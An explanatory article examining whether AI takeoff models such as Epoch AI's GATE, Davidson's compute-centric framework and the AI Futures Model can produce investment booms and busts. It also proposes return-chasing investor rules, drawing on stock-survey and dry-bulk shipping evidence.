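# Overinvestment and busts in AI takeoff models with return-chasing investors

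## What an AI takeoff model is and where investment enters it

An AI takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast artificial intelligence goes from doing part of human work to doing all of it, and of what drives the pace. Economists and AI researchers use these models to estimate, for example, how many years might pass between AI handling a fifth of paid tasks and handling nearly all of them. The user supplies assumptions about how quickly chips improve, how much computing power a system needs to do a given job, and how much money is invested each year. The model then calculates how computing power, the share of work that AI can do, and often economic output change over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework among the early formal models of this kind.

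Any such path is conditional on the model's inputs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that lets the public run its own takeoff model online, warns users that the output depends on a range of assumptions and does not represent the organisation's forecasts. A run in which AI can do most work within twenty years shows what follows from the inputs, and using it as a forecast requires a separate argument that those inputs are right.

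### Once round the loop

An AI company spends money on compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems. In practice, this means chips, buildings to house them and electricity. Researchers also find better algorithms, which let the same chips accomplish more. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress alone cut the computation needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. Modellers combine hardware and software in a measure called effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a firm doubles its chips while its researchers halve the computation needed for a given result, its effective compute quadruples.

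Part of that effective compute trains new AI systems, and systems with more training can do more kinds of tasks. The rest runs the trained systems, and more compute allows more copies to work at once. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calls these copies "digital workers". The range of tasks and the number of copies together determine how much useful work AI does, and that work earns revenue.

In a model of the whole economy, the payment appears as extra output, and households or firms reinvest a share of it. In practice, it arrives as the revenue of particular companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI systems, is one of the clearest examples. Its quarterly revenue rose from $376 million at the start of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while its spending on compute fell from 251% of sales to 48%, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic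 any time soon* (2026). In dollars, compute spending rose from roughly $0.9 billion a quarter to $5.6 billion. Sales in early 2025 did not cover the compute bill, and investors paid the difference because they expected revenue later.

Revenue and expectations together therefore determine the next round of spending, which closes the loop. Modellers can base the step from compute to capability on engineering regularities, because researchers have measured how performance improves with scale. They have no comparable regularity for the step from earnings to new spending, which depends on what people believe about the future. Some models leave this step out. Cunningham and colleagues hold compute fixed in their baseline version because they want to know whether AI research could speed itself up without more hardware. They let higher output finance more compute only in a later version.

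### Three ways to decide how much to spend

The investment rule in a takeoff model is the equation or assumption that sets how much money goes into AI in each period. Every takeoff model has one, even if it only keeps investment constant.

The simplest way to model investment is a fixed schedule. The modeller assumes that spending grows by, say, 25% a year until it reaches some share of the economy. Nothing that happens during the run changes this, so spending is the same whether the AI systems earn ten times their cost or nothing. This is a reasonable stopgap, particularly over a few years for which companies have already announced their budgets.

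Economists more often model investment as an optimal plan. A social planner, a single decision-maker, chooses all investment to maximise the welfare of a representative household. The planner usually has perfect foresight, which means it knows the model's whole future path. The baseline version of *GATE* works this way. A planner who foresees an enormous payoff will spend long before any revenue appears. At *GATE*'s default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, a result that Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic.

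The remaining possibility is that investors react to recent returns. These return-chasing investors look at what AI capacity earned last year, or at whether its earnings were rising or falling, expect more of the same, and order new capacity accordingly. Because they judge the future only from the recent past, they can all be wrong at the same time.

### A town with too many bakeries

In a simple example, a town has four bakeries. Opening one costs $300,000, and running it costs $60,000 a year in flour and wages plus $30,000 a year in wear on the ovens, which last ten years. The town spends $720,000 a year on bread, split equally among the bakeries.

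| Bakeries | Sales per bakery | Profit after all costs | Return on $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $180,000 | $90,000 | 30% |
| 6 | $120,000 | $30,000 | 10% |
| 8 | $90,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 12 | $60,000 | −$30,000 | −10% |

The return is the yearly profit, after running costs and wear, as a share of what the equipment cost. Suppose the normal return is 10%, which is enough for people to replace a worn-out oven but not enough for them to rush to open new shops. At that return, the town has room for six bakeries. Capacity is the stock of installed ovens or, for AI, of installed chips, data centres and power.

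After the four existing bakeries earn 30% for a year, eight residents each decide to open one. Fitting out a bakery takes a year, and this delay between ordering capacity and having it in service is called the build lag. The existing bakeries keep earning 30% during the lag, so the seventh and eighth newcomers see no sign that six others are also opening bakeries. Each decision is reasonable on its own, because a fifth bakery would earn 18% if no others opened.

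Then all eight open. With twelve bakeries, the town has overshot, meaning that capacity has risen above the level that earns a normal return. A glut follows, a period in which capacity stands idle or rents for less than its full cost. Bread sells for a third of its old price. Oven orders fall from eight a year to none, and this sharp fall in investment spending is called a bust.

The ovens are still there, though. Sales of $60,000 exactly cover flour and wages, so an owner loses nothing by staying open and merely cannot afford to replace the equipment. The town drifts back towards six bakeries over several years, as ovens wear out. (All of this assumes that the town spends the same total on bread whatever the price. If cheap bread made people eat a great deal more of it, the losses would be smaller, and the same holds for cheap compute.)

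The other two investment rules give different results in the same town. On a fixed schedule of one new bakery a year, the town passes six bakeries in the third year and keeps building. The result is a glut but no bust, because losses don't affect the schedule. A planner with perfect foresight orders two bakeries and stops. Orders still drop from two to none, even though the planner never builds an oven the town turns out not to need, so a fall in spending does not by itself prove that anyone overbuilt. Only the return-chasing investors produce the whole sequence of boom, overshoot, glut and bust without the modeller writing it in beforehand.

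### Share prices, orders and machines

People use "crash" for at least three different events, and a takeoff model has to distinguish them because its results depend on how much compute exists.

A fall in share prices changes who is rich but does not directly reduce the amount of compute. In October 2026 the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value as investors doubted that AI spending would pay off quickly enough, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). No data centre shut down as a result, and by the end of that month Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had reported a record quarter of capital spending, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Share prices can still affect compute indirectly, through the cost of raising money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed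 its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Selling the same number of shares at a much lower price would have paid for far fewer chips.

A fall in investment affects the available compute late and by less than one might think. Suppose firms own 100 units of capacity, add 50 a year and lose 10 a year to wear. If they halve their orders, capacity still grows by 15 units a year, and it shrinks only if orders drop below 10. Even these effects begin only after everything already on order has arrived, which can take years for data centres. Fitzgerald notes that Meta will begin leasing one site in Texas in 2028 and another in Louisiana in 2029, and that Microsoft trimmed its 2026 budget by $5 billion simply because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Spending had not fallen as of the third quarter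 of 2026, but in Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI data-centre operators to announce a cut within six months (PYMNTS, *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 2026).

Installed capacity falls when machines are scrapped or wear out faster than their owners replace them. This is the rarest of the three and the most damaging to the pace of AI, but it happens slowly. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes into servers and networking equipment, to which the company generally assigns a useful life of six years. The rest goes into data centres, with useful lives of seven to forty years. These are accounting estimates, and a chip may become uneconomic sooner, but a firm that stopped buying altogether would probably still be running most of its recent machines two years later.

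### The sums at the end of 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before, and Fitzgerald puts their combined plans for the full year at between $720 billion and $740 billion. Not all of this is for AI; Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion that quarter. Revenue is usually reported as a run rate, or annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October, up from $71 billion a month earlier, according to company disclosures reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's latest figure is $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to unnamed people cited in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan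 Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify that figure. OpenAI's finance chief said publicly that the company had ended September close to $50 billion, so the level seems better supported than the claim that growth has stalled. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to the filing covered in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so any total of the two is rough.

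Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to spend far more than they take in. Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That equals eleven years of sales at October's rate, and the company expects to incur about half of it before the end of 2030. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Commitments this large make sense only if revenue keeps climbing steeply, and they are the clearest sign that investment in the loop now depends more on expectations than on past earnings.

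Large technology companies used to fund investment from the cash their businesses generated, and they carried less debt than other firms. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a shift towards borrowing as their spending outgrew that cash. Loans to AI companies from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, rose from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and from under 1% of all such lending to nearly 8%. The gap between spending and cash has widened since the bulletin was published in January 2026. In the first nine months of that year, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle put $556.9 billion into capital spending and generated $542.9 billion of cash from operations, the first such shortfall since 2011, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express.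 The same five companies sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds over those months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), which gives no source for the figure.

Aldasoro and colleagues are fairly calm about the size of the boom. They put US investment in data centres and chip factories at about 1% of GDP in mid-2025, half as large as the rise in technology investment during the dot-com years. Capital spending at the five big firms has doubled since then, so this comparison understates the current boom. They are more concerned that lenders charge AI companies about the same interest margin as other private-credit borrowers (6.2 percentage points against 6.1), while share prices imply extraordinary future profits. Either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the earnings.

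The move to debt changes the investment rule in two ways. A firm that borrows is no longer limited to what its past profits can pay for and can order as much capacity as lenders will finance based on their expectations, which leaves more room to overshoot. It also owes interest whether or not the new capacity earns anything.

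## Checking whether a takeoff model can produce a bust

The bakery boom and bust came from backward-looking owners, a build lag and limited demand. A takeoff model without features like these will show smooth growth whatever numbers the user enters, so its charts are no evidence that real investors will avoid a bust. A reader can check for these features by answering six questions from the model's documentation.

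1. What sets spending? Somewhere an equation or a column of inputs fixes AI investment in each period. It may depend on the calendar, on past earnings or on the whole future.
2. Whose expectations does the rule contain? They may belong to one planner, to many investors or to nobody.
3. Can those expectations turn out too high? Investors who err only through caution will underbuild.
4. Does capacity arrive late?
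5. Does extra capacity lower what capacity earns? If it doesn't, there can be no glut.
6. Can spending fall because results disappoint?

A model may include uncertainty or show falling spending and still be unable to produce a bust. It may rule out excessive optimism despite the uncertainty, and spending may fall for reasons unrelated to disappointment, as it did when the bakery planner ordered two shops and stopped. The build lag is the only ingredient a bust doesn't need, because investors who expect far too much will overbuild even if chips arrive immediately. But a lag makes a small error much more expensive, because investors keep placing orders until the first bad result comes in.

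Someone who can run the code can check more quickly by halving AI's earnings from the fifth year onwards and comparing spending with the original run. If spending doesn't change, it follows a schedule. If it changes in the first year, the decision-maker foresaw the cut. If it changes only in the sixth year, after the poor results have come in, the model contains investors who react to events, and it is worth looking for a bust.

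### GATE's planner

In *GATE*, one social planner makes every decision. Each year it divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research into better chips, research into better algorithms, and ordinary capital such as factories. It also decides how much compute goes to training new AI systems and how much to running existing ones. Its aim is to make this total as large as possible:

$$\int_0^\infty u(c(t))\,e^{-rt}\,dt,\qquad\text{where}\quad u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}$$

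Here c(t) is consumption per person at time t, and u measures how much that consumption is worth to a household. The rate r is 4.75% a year by default (a 5% discount on the future, less 0.25% population growth), and η controls how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. At the default η of 1.45, a household whose consumption has doubled values one more dollar only 37% as much as before. The planner therefore cuts today's consumption only if the payoff to richer households later is large.

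To find the best plan, the software starts with a guess for five numbers in each of 160 years, 800 in all, and adjusts them together until further changes stop helping or it reaches its limit of attempts. The planner therefore has perfect foresight, in the sense that what chips will earn in 2060 helps determine how many it buys in 2025.

It is also why the planner never overbuilds by mistake. If a plan included a chip that would never earn back its cost, the planner would know this in advance and could raise the total by skipping the chip and letting households spend the money on consumption. Since the planner picks the best plan, it would not choose one that included the chip.

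The planner may still accept poor returns for a while, because in *GATE* buying compute quickly costs more than buying it slowly. Let g be the year's purchases as a share of the existing stock, a an adjustment period in years, and χ an exponent that Epoch AI sets above 2. A dollar's worth of compute at list price then costs

$$\frac{(1+ag)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a g}$$

dollars. With illustrative values of a = 1 and χ = 3, adding 10% to the stock within a year costs about 1.1 times the list price, doubling it costs 2.3 times, and quadrupling it costs 7 times. A planner who foresees a great need for chips in 2030 will start buying early and put up with low earnings in the meantime. On a chart this could pass for overbuilding.

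These costs also stand in for the build lag. Epoch AI notes that a chip factory takes roughly 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, but it represents this difficulty as a higher price and adds chips to the stock as soon as the planner pays for them. A higher price slows a builder down, as a delay would, but only a delay hides how much everyone else has ordered.

Extra capacity does lower returns in *GATE*, because human and AI work are complements, so a lot more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Suppose AI does half of all tasks and people do the rest, with equal numbers of workers on each task at the start. At the default settings, ten times as many workers on the AI half raises the economy's total labour input by a factor of 2.1. Another tenfold increase adds only 27% to that, and no quantity of chips could take the total past 2.9 times its starting level unless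 AI learned new tasks. *GATE* doesn't include investors who order chips based on last year's earnings, though such investors could easily lose money in this economy.

The planner can cut spending as far as zero. Compute in the model wears out or becomes obsolete at about 30% a year, so a complete halt would quickly shrink the stock of compute. (Google's six-year useful life for servers implies about half that rate.) But because the planner has perfect foresight, any halt would have been planned from the first year.

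### Uncertainty and the myopic planner

Epoch AI offers an add-on for users who find an all-knowing planner unrealistic. The add-on makes the planner uncertain about how far automation will go. The planner then considers several curves that link compute to the share of tasks AI can do. The curves are identical at first, but only one reaches full automation, while the others flatten out at lower shares.

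For example, AI might stall at 30% of tasks (25% probability), stall at 60% (25%), or reach 100% (50%). The planner can't tell these possibilities apart until AI passes 30%. The planner then rules out the stall at 30% and rescales the remaining probabilities, which raises the probability of full automation from 50% to 67%. When AI passes 60%, full automation becomes certain.

The planner in *GATE* never receives bad news, because the software always simulates the curve on which AI reaches full automation. Epoch AI chose this deliberately because it mainly wanted to study the transition to full automation. *GATE* mentions disappointments among the events that can shift investment, but a real disappointment would require AI to stall, which can't happen in this version. Doubt about reaching full automation makes the planner spend less at the start, and later discoveries give it reasons to spend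 more.

The model could show a bust if a small change let users choose a stalling curve as the true one. The planner must already work out what it would do if AI stalled at 30% in order to weigh its options, and the solver keeps a separate plan for each set of curves that the evidence has not ruled out. The charts would then show the plan for a stall, probably with a sharp cut in spending on training. This bust would result from a reasonable bet that failed rather than from chasing returns.

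Another add-on models underinvestment in research. A firm that discovers a better algorithm rarely keeps the whole benefit, because rivals copy it, so firms do less research than would be best for everyone. Epoch AI imitates this with a "myopic" planner who underestimates the returns to research by a factor ξ, the R&D wedge. The software first calculates the best plan under this mistaken belief, then runs the economy with the true returns. The plan stays fixed even though chips and algorithms improve faster every year than the planner expected.

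This planner's false beliefs lead to too little investment. Setting ξ below 1 would make the planner expect too much from research, but even that would not cause a bust, because the planner never changes course when results disappoint. Epoch AI considered recalculating the plan every year, which would have left the planner "constantly surprised", but has not done so because it would take much more computing time. A model whose planner expected too much, revised the plan each year and learned from the results would meet most of the conditions for a bust.

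### Twenty-five trillion dollars

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the default planner, acting on its foresight, invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That is fifty times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and more than thirty times what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. The planner invests this much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all of their work, making that happen even slightly sooner would be worth an enormous sum.

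Potlogea and Ho used the model's add-ons to try to close the gap between the model's investment and actual investment. An R&D wedge of 10 barely changed the first year's spending. Adding uncertainty as well, with even odds that automation stalls at 30% or reaches 100%, reduced spending from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still more than $16 trillion. They suggest that the remaining gap may exist because investors expect regulation or punitive taxes, doubt that robots can cheaply take over physical work, or are copying each other. They also accept that investors may see an error in the model, and they can't say which explanation matters most.

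They nevertheless take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, and add that if the model is even close to right, current spending is too cautious to count as a bubble. But there could still be a bubble in the sense that matters to investors, because the planner counts all benefits to households, whereas an investor counts only revenue. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and its users gain $300 million from it, but competition between AI companies means they pay only $80 million. The planner would build it, but an investor would lose $20 million. With enough data centres like this one, the world could have too little compute by the planner's standard and still have more than can earn a normal return.

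The $25 trillion is also evidence against using the planner to describe how investors behave. It is the figure for the model's first year, when actual spending is easiest to check, and it is too high by well over a factor of ten.

Real investors probably behave more like those in Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, who expand perhaps tenfold at a time and check the returns before continuing. An investor who stops after the first of three such steps has risked about 1% of the final budget. Because these investors respond to observed returns, they are much closer to return-chasers than the planner is. The safety of this approach depends on the build lag. If a data centre takes two years to build and competition forces investors to order the next one after a year, they commit to the larger step before the smaller one has earned anything.

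### When a planner can stand in for a market

Economists often defend the use of a planner by arguing that a well-functioning market would reach the same result. In a review of the model for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub writes that, apart from research spillovers, the planner's solution is also the market's if markets are sufficiently complete.

Markets are complete when people can trade today on everything that might happen later. The owner of a planned data centre could sell computing time for 2030 in advance, at one price if AI has automated most work by then and at another if it has stalled. A rival considering building another data centre could tell from these prices that plenty of capacity was already planned. No real market comes close to being complete. The equivalence between the market's outcome and the planner's also requires traders whose beliefs are as good as the planner's,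 because if everyone wrongly expects last year's returns to continue, the advance prices will contain the same error.

Golub also points out that when the winner takes almost the whole market, firms may overinvest to strengthen their claim to later monopoly profits. They can do this without any mistaken beliefs. He recommends adding wedges to the model, meaning effective taxes or subsidies that push investment away from the planner's optimum. He expects that they would be easy to add and could have a large effect on timelines. Wedges would help with many policy questions, but they don't explain a bust. A constant subsidy raises investment permanently. A subsidy that grows and then disappears produces a boom and a collapse only because the modeller chose that path for the subsidy.

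He found the curves on the model's website too jagged and suggested smoothing them, but the jagged parts are the first place to look for busts. Epoch AI warns that unintuitive results may be optimisation errors, and recommends changing the settings slightly to see whether the result persists. If a dip in spending disappears after such a change, it was probably a calculation error.

### Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model

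In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run. The increase can come from better algorithms, cheaper hardware and more spending.

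In a simple version of the model without any help from AI, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, then more slowly, about 2.5-fold, once developers can no longer devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to their largest run. Crossing the gap then takes around eight years. The full model adds further bottlenecks, which lengthen this to about twelve years, and then adds AI's acceleration of research and economic growth, which shortens it to about five.

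In the full model, investment grows at an assumed pace until AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Investors then "wake up" to AI's economic potential, and investment grows faster. A larger economy raises investment further. The wake-up point depends on what AI can do, so it is the same whether AI companies are making or losing money.

Once these investors have woken up to AI's potential, nothing in the model makes them lose interest. If AI quickly mastered the easiest fifth of cognitive work and then made little headway for five years, real investors would probably start asking for their money back, but in the model their spending would keep rising with the schedule and the economy. Davidson does let the share of income going to a group of tasks shrink as AI takes them over, which ought to worry investors, but this doesn't affect how much they invest. He also leaves out delays between developing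 and deploying AI, which in practice are one reason revenue might arrive later than lenders expect.

A schedule can be wrong, but the error is then the modeller's, and nobody in the model reacts to it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that both compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. Updating his model with the newer data moves its median date for full automation from around 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

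The AI Futures Model forecasts when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding, and how soon far more capable systems would follow. Researchers in the model need compute for experiments, and in some simulations takeoff stalls until more compute arrives. The model's developers supply one time series for the leading AI project's compute and another for its staff, so the model doesn't calculate how much compute anyone buys. They see a significant chance that growth will slow soon as companies reach limits on chip production, investment, hiring and energy, and the series allow for this. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of the roughly five-year difference between this model's date for superhuman coding and that of its April 2025 predecessor.

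AI's earnings have no effect on the compute series, and the developers don't model how AI might speed up chip production or the wider economy. They track revenue separately. If it kept growing at the late-2025 rate of about 4.1-fold a year from a base of $20 billion, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, though they note that revenue trends change often. One of the developers would shorten his timelines if revenue at least quadrupled in 2026 and lengthen them if it at most doubled.

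A model of this kind can calculate the consequences of a bust but can't produce one. A user could replace the compute series with one that climbs until 2027 and then stays flat. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) does something similar when it estimates the delay from slower growth in OpenAI's compute. The user still has to decide when the bust begins and how deep it goes.

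### When leaving out the cycle does no harm

None of these modellers set out to study booms. Epoch AI used a planner in *GATE* because it is easier to compute and because a market would have required arbitrary decisions about how many firms compete, how they set prices and who owns the algorithms. It regards *GATE* as a benchmark for an economy with few frictions, most useful for broad patterns. Because it uses a planner, the model has no prices, wages or interest rates, so it lacks the rental price for compute that would determine a return-chasing investor's return.

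For some questions, it hardly matters if a model leaves out busts. If someone wants to know whether AI could do most work by 2060, two years of low investment in the early 2030s will probably not change the answer. A bust also matters less if progress comes mainly from better algorithms, as it does in most runs of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, although research on algorithms needs compute too.

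The omission is much harder to defend when estimating the length of takeoff. The median takeoff in Davidson's simulations lasts about three years, and one in ten lasts less than ten months. A two-year freeze in orders would be comparable in length to the whole takeoff. However, a freeze long before takeoff might delay its start without lengthening it.

A boom can also distort a model that contains no investors, if the modeller extrapolates a growth rate that investors have inflated by chasing recent returns. If capital spending at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta kept growing at its latest rate of 84% a year, it would rise more than elevenfold in four years. If the sustainable rate were 40% and return-chasing accounted for the rest, spending would almost quadruple over the same period.

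Epoch AI's *AI 2030* forecasts that compute and investment will keep growing exponentially until 2030, but it lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why that growth might not continue. This is a good argument for including investors in a takeoff model.

Potlogea and Ho worry that the more mechanisms they add to slow their model's explosive growth, the more they may be forcing it to give the answer they want. Adding return-chasing investors carries the same risk, since a modeller can get a bust of almost any size by making the investors react strongly enough to profits. The strength of that reaction therefore has to come from evidence about how investors behave.

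The last row of the table gives a change that could allow each model to produce a bust.

| | *GATE*, default | *GATE* with uncertainty | *GATE* with R&D wedge | Davidson | *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets spending? | Optimal plan | Optimal plan, revised as AI improves | Plan fixed at the start | Assumed growth, faster after "wake-up", plus economic growth | Input series for compute |
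| Whose expectations? | Planner's | Planner's | Planner's | Investors', reduced to a trigger | Nobody's inside the model |
| Can they be too high? | No | No, surprises are always good | No, if ξ is above 1 | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| Does capacity arrive late? | No, but haste costs more | No, but haste costs more | No, but haste costs more | Leaves out deployment delays | Only if the input series allows for it |
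| Does extra capacity lower returns? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but spending doesn't respond | Not modelled |
| Can disappointment cut spending? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Change that could allow a bust | Replace the planner with investors who can be wrong | Let AI stall below full automation | Let the planner expect too much, then learn and revise | Make spending depend on AI's earnings | Make compute depend on AI's earnings |

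## Writing a rule for investors who chase returns

A takeoff model in which disappointing earnings can cut spending needs two equations. One turns past returns into a forecast, and the other turns the forecast into orders. The second can be simple:

$$o_t=\max\{0,\;d+b\,(F_t-r^*)\}$$

Here o is the year's orders as a share of existing capacity, d is the share that wears out in a year, F is the return investors forecast, r* is the normal return, and b measures how strongly orders respond to expected returns. If, for example, d and r* are both 10% and b is 2, investors who expect the normal return only replace worn-out machines, while investors who expect a 20% return place orders equal to 30% of existing capacity. Whether a given b produces an overshoot depends on the build lag and on how much demand grows when prices fall.

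The forecast is harder to settle, because economists have several rules for it and each gives a different boom.

### Four forecasts from the same three years

Suppose AI capacity earned 10% two years ago, 15% last year and 20% this year. Under static expectations, investors assume that the latest return will persist:

$$F_t=r_t$$

The latest return is 20%, so they forecast 20%.
They order 30% of existing capacity.

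This rule has no setting to adjust, so a modeller can't tune it to get a bust of the desired size. It would be the best possible forecast if changes in returns were unpredictable. In a competitive industry, though, high returns attract new capacity, which brings returns back down. The bakery newcomers overlooked this, and so do the producers in the cobweb model, a theory from the 1930s in which firms choose next season's output as if today's price would last.

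Adaptive expectations move only part of the way towards the latest return:

$$F_t=F_{t-1}+\lambda\,(r_t-F_{t-1})$$

With λ = 0.5 and an initial forecast of 10%, the 15% return raises the forecast to 12.5%. The 20% return then raises it to 16.25%.

The forecast is a weighted average of all past returns, with less weight on older ones. That is plausible for people with long experience of an industry, who don't discard it after one good year. But adaptive investors react late. While returns are rising, their forecasts are too low and they underbuild, and they become too optimistic only after returns have started to fall.

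Trend extrapolation adds the latest change to the latest return:

$$F_t=r_t+\gamma\,(r_t-r_{t-1})$$

Returns have just risen by 5 points, from 15% to 20%.
With γ = 1, investors expect another 5 points and forecast 25%.

This rule has an advantage over the previous two when modelling AI. A rule based on the level of returns has trouble starting a boom in an industry that is still losing money. While Anthropic's sales didn't cover its compute bill, an investor who looked only at the level of returns would have refused to pay for any more compute, but one who looked at the direction could have seen the bill shrinking relative to sales. The drawback of this rule is that a modeller can tune γ.

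Diagnostic expectations start from the best forecast that the available information allows, written E, and exaggerate whatever has changed in it:

$$F_t=E_t[r_{t+1}]+\theta\,\big(E_t[r_{t+1}]-E_{t-1}[r_{t+1}]\big)$$

If half of any gap from the normal return closes each year, the best forecast for next year has risen from 11.25% to 15%. With θ = 1, investors add that 3.75-point rise a second time and forecast 18.75%.

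These investors still respond to real information, and setting θ to zero makes them fully rational, so the same equation covers rational investors and those who exaggerate. They can also react to news other than returns. An unexpectedly capable AI system could raise the best forecast, and the exaggeration with it, before the system had earned anything. But the modeller has to supply the best forecast, and AI has very little history to estimate it from.

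The rules differ even more when returns turn. The table adds a fourth year in which capacity earns 12%, still above normal.

| Rule | Forecast after 10, 15, 20 | Orders | Forecast after a fall to 12 | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 20% | 30% | 12% | 14% |
| Adaptive, λ = 0.5 | 16.25% | 22.5% | 14.1% | 18.3% |
| Trend, γ = 1 | 25% | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| Diagnostic, θ = 1 | 18.75% | 27.5% | 9.5% | 9% |
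| Best forecast | 15% | 20% | 11% | 12% |

Trend-followers go from the largest orders to none in a single year, while adaptive investors barely slow down and keep building into the glut. The choice of rule therefore largely determines whether a model shows a sudden bust or a long period of poor returns. How fast orders fell in past busts is useful evidence for choosing between the two rules.

A build lag widens the differences, because investors have to forecast the return at delivery. If capacity takes two years to arrive, trend-followers add 5 points for each year and forecast 30%, while static investors stay at 20%. The best forecast for that date is 12.5%, and diagnostic investors expect about 14.4%, since old news matters less the further ahead they look. The assumptions that investors follow trends and that the lag is long therefore reinforce each other in a model.

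### Surveys of stock-market investors

Most of the direct evidence on how investors forecast comes from the stock market. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) compared six American surveys covering various periods between 1963 and 2011. The respondents ranged from small investors to chief financial officers, and one series tracked the advice in investment newsletters. People generally expected higher returns after share prices had risen. Company earnings and unemployment explained little of their optimism once Greenwood and Shleifer allowed for past returns and the level of share prices. Investors also seem to have meant their answers, because more money flowed into share funds when they were optimistic.

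Converted into percentages, the return expectations of Gallup's respondents peaked at 14.3% in January 2000, shortly before the dot-com crash, and reached their low of 3.9% in February 2009, just before share prices began to recover.

Across the whole Gallup series, when investors expected returns one percentage point higher, actual returns were about 2 points lower over the next year and 7.5 points lower over the next three. The one-year result is too noisy to distinguish from no relationship. The three-year result is statistically much clearer, but Gallup's survey started only in 1996, so the data cover about five separate three-year periods. The newsletter series goes back to 1963 and shows the same pattern, with three-year returns 5.3 points lower instead of 7.5, so the result is less likely to come from two unusual crashes.

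Past returns also predict investors' forecasting mistakes. After high returns, people on average expect more than they later receive, according to *The Return of Survey Expectations*, an overview from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) cite several other survey studies in which investors are most optimistic in good times.

Greenwood and Shleifer estimated how much weight investors give to each past quarter's return. On average across the surveys, a quarter's return counted for 56% as much as the following quarter's, so it lost about nine-tenths of its influence within a year. The adaptive rule produces the same pattern when λ is 0.44 a quarter.

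Investors reacted much less to past returns than the adaptive rule implies. In the surveys, a 20% rise in share prices over a year raised the expected return by an estimated 1.8 percentage points, whereas investors following the rule exactly would have raised it by about 18. A modeller guided by these surveys would keep the rule's short memory and shrink the response by a factor of ten. But that factor comes from data on shares, whose past returns barely help predict future ones. High returns on chips or ships last for a while because competitors need time to build, so some reaction to them is sensible.

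### Shipowners who forget about other shipowners

Orders for cargo ships more closely resemble orders for data centres. A dry-bulk carrier, which hauls iron ore, coal or grain, takes 18 to 36 months to build. Hundreds of firms own these ships. Their customers have few alternatives, so lower freight rates bring in little extra business. Greenwood and Hanson (2013) studied this market in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, using monthly data from 1976 to 2011.

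In 2001, a five-year-old ship of a common size rented for $5,325 a day and sold for $14 million. By December 2007 such a ship rented for $61,000 a day and sold for $89 million, and by 2011 both figures had fallen nearly to their 2001 levels. Outstanding orders rose from under 10% of the existing fleet in December 2001 to more than 75% in August 2008. Buyers paid as if high rents would last, although the correlation between a ship's earnings from one year to the next had historically been only 20%.

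When net orders over the past year were one standard deviation above average, owners earned about 11 percentage points less over the following year. The order data begin only in 1996 and are dominated by one very large boom, but data on deliveries and scrapping give a similar result from 1976 onwards. When prices peaked in November 2007, the historical relationship implied that owners would lose 41% over the next year relative to safe government debt, but they actually lost 75%.

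Greenwood and Hanson explain this with a model in which shipowners can overestimate how long a surge in demand will last and underestimate how many ships their rivals will order. The model allows each error to be zero, and Greenwood and Hanson searched for the sizes that best reproduced the actual behaviour of earnings, prices and returns.

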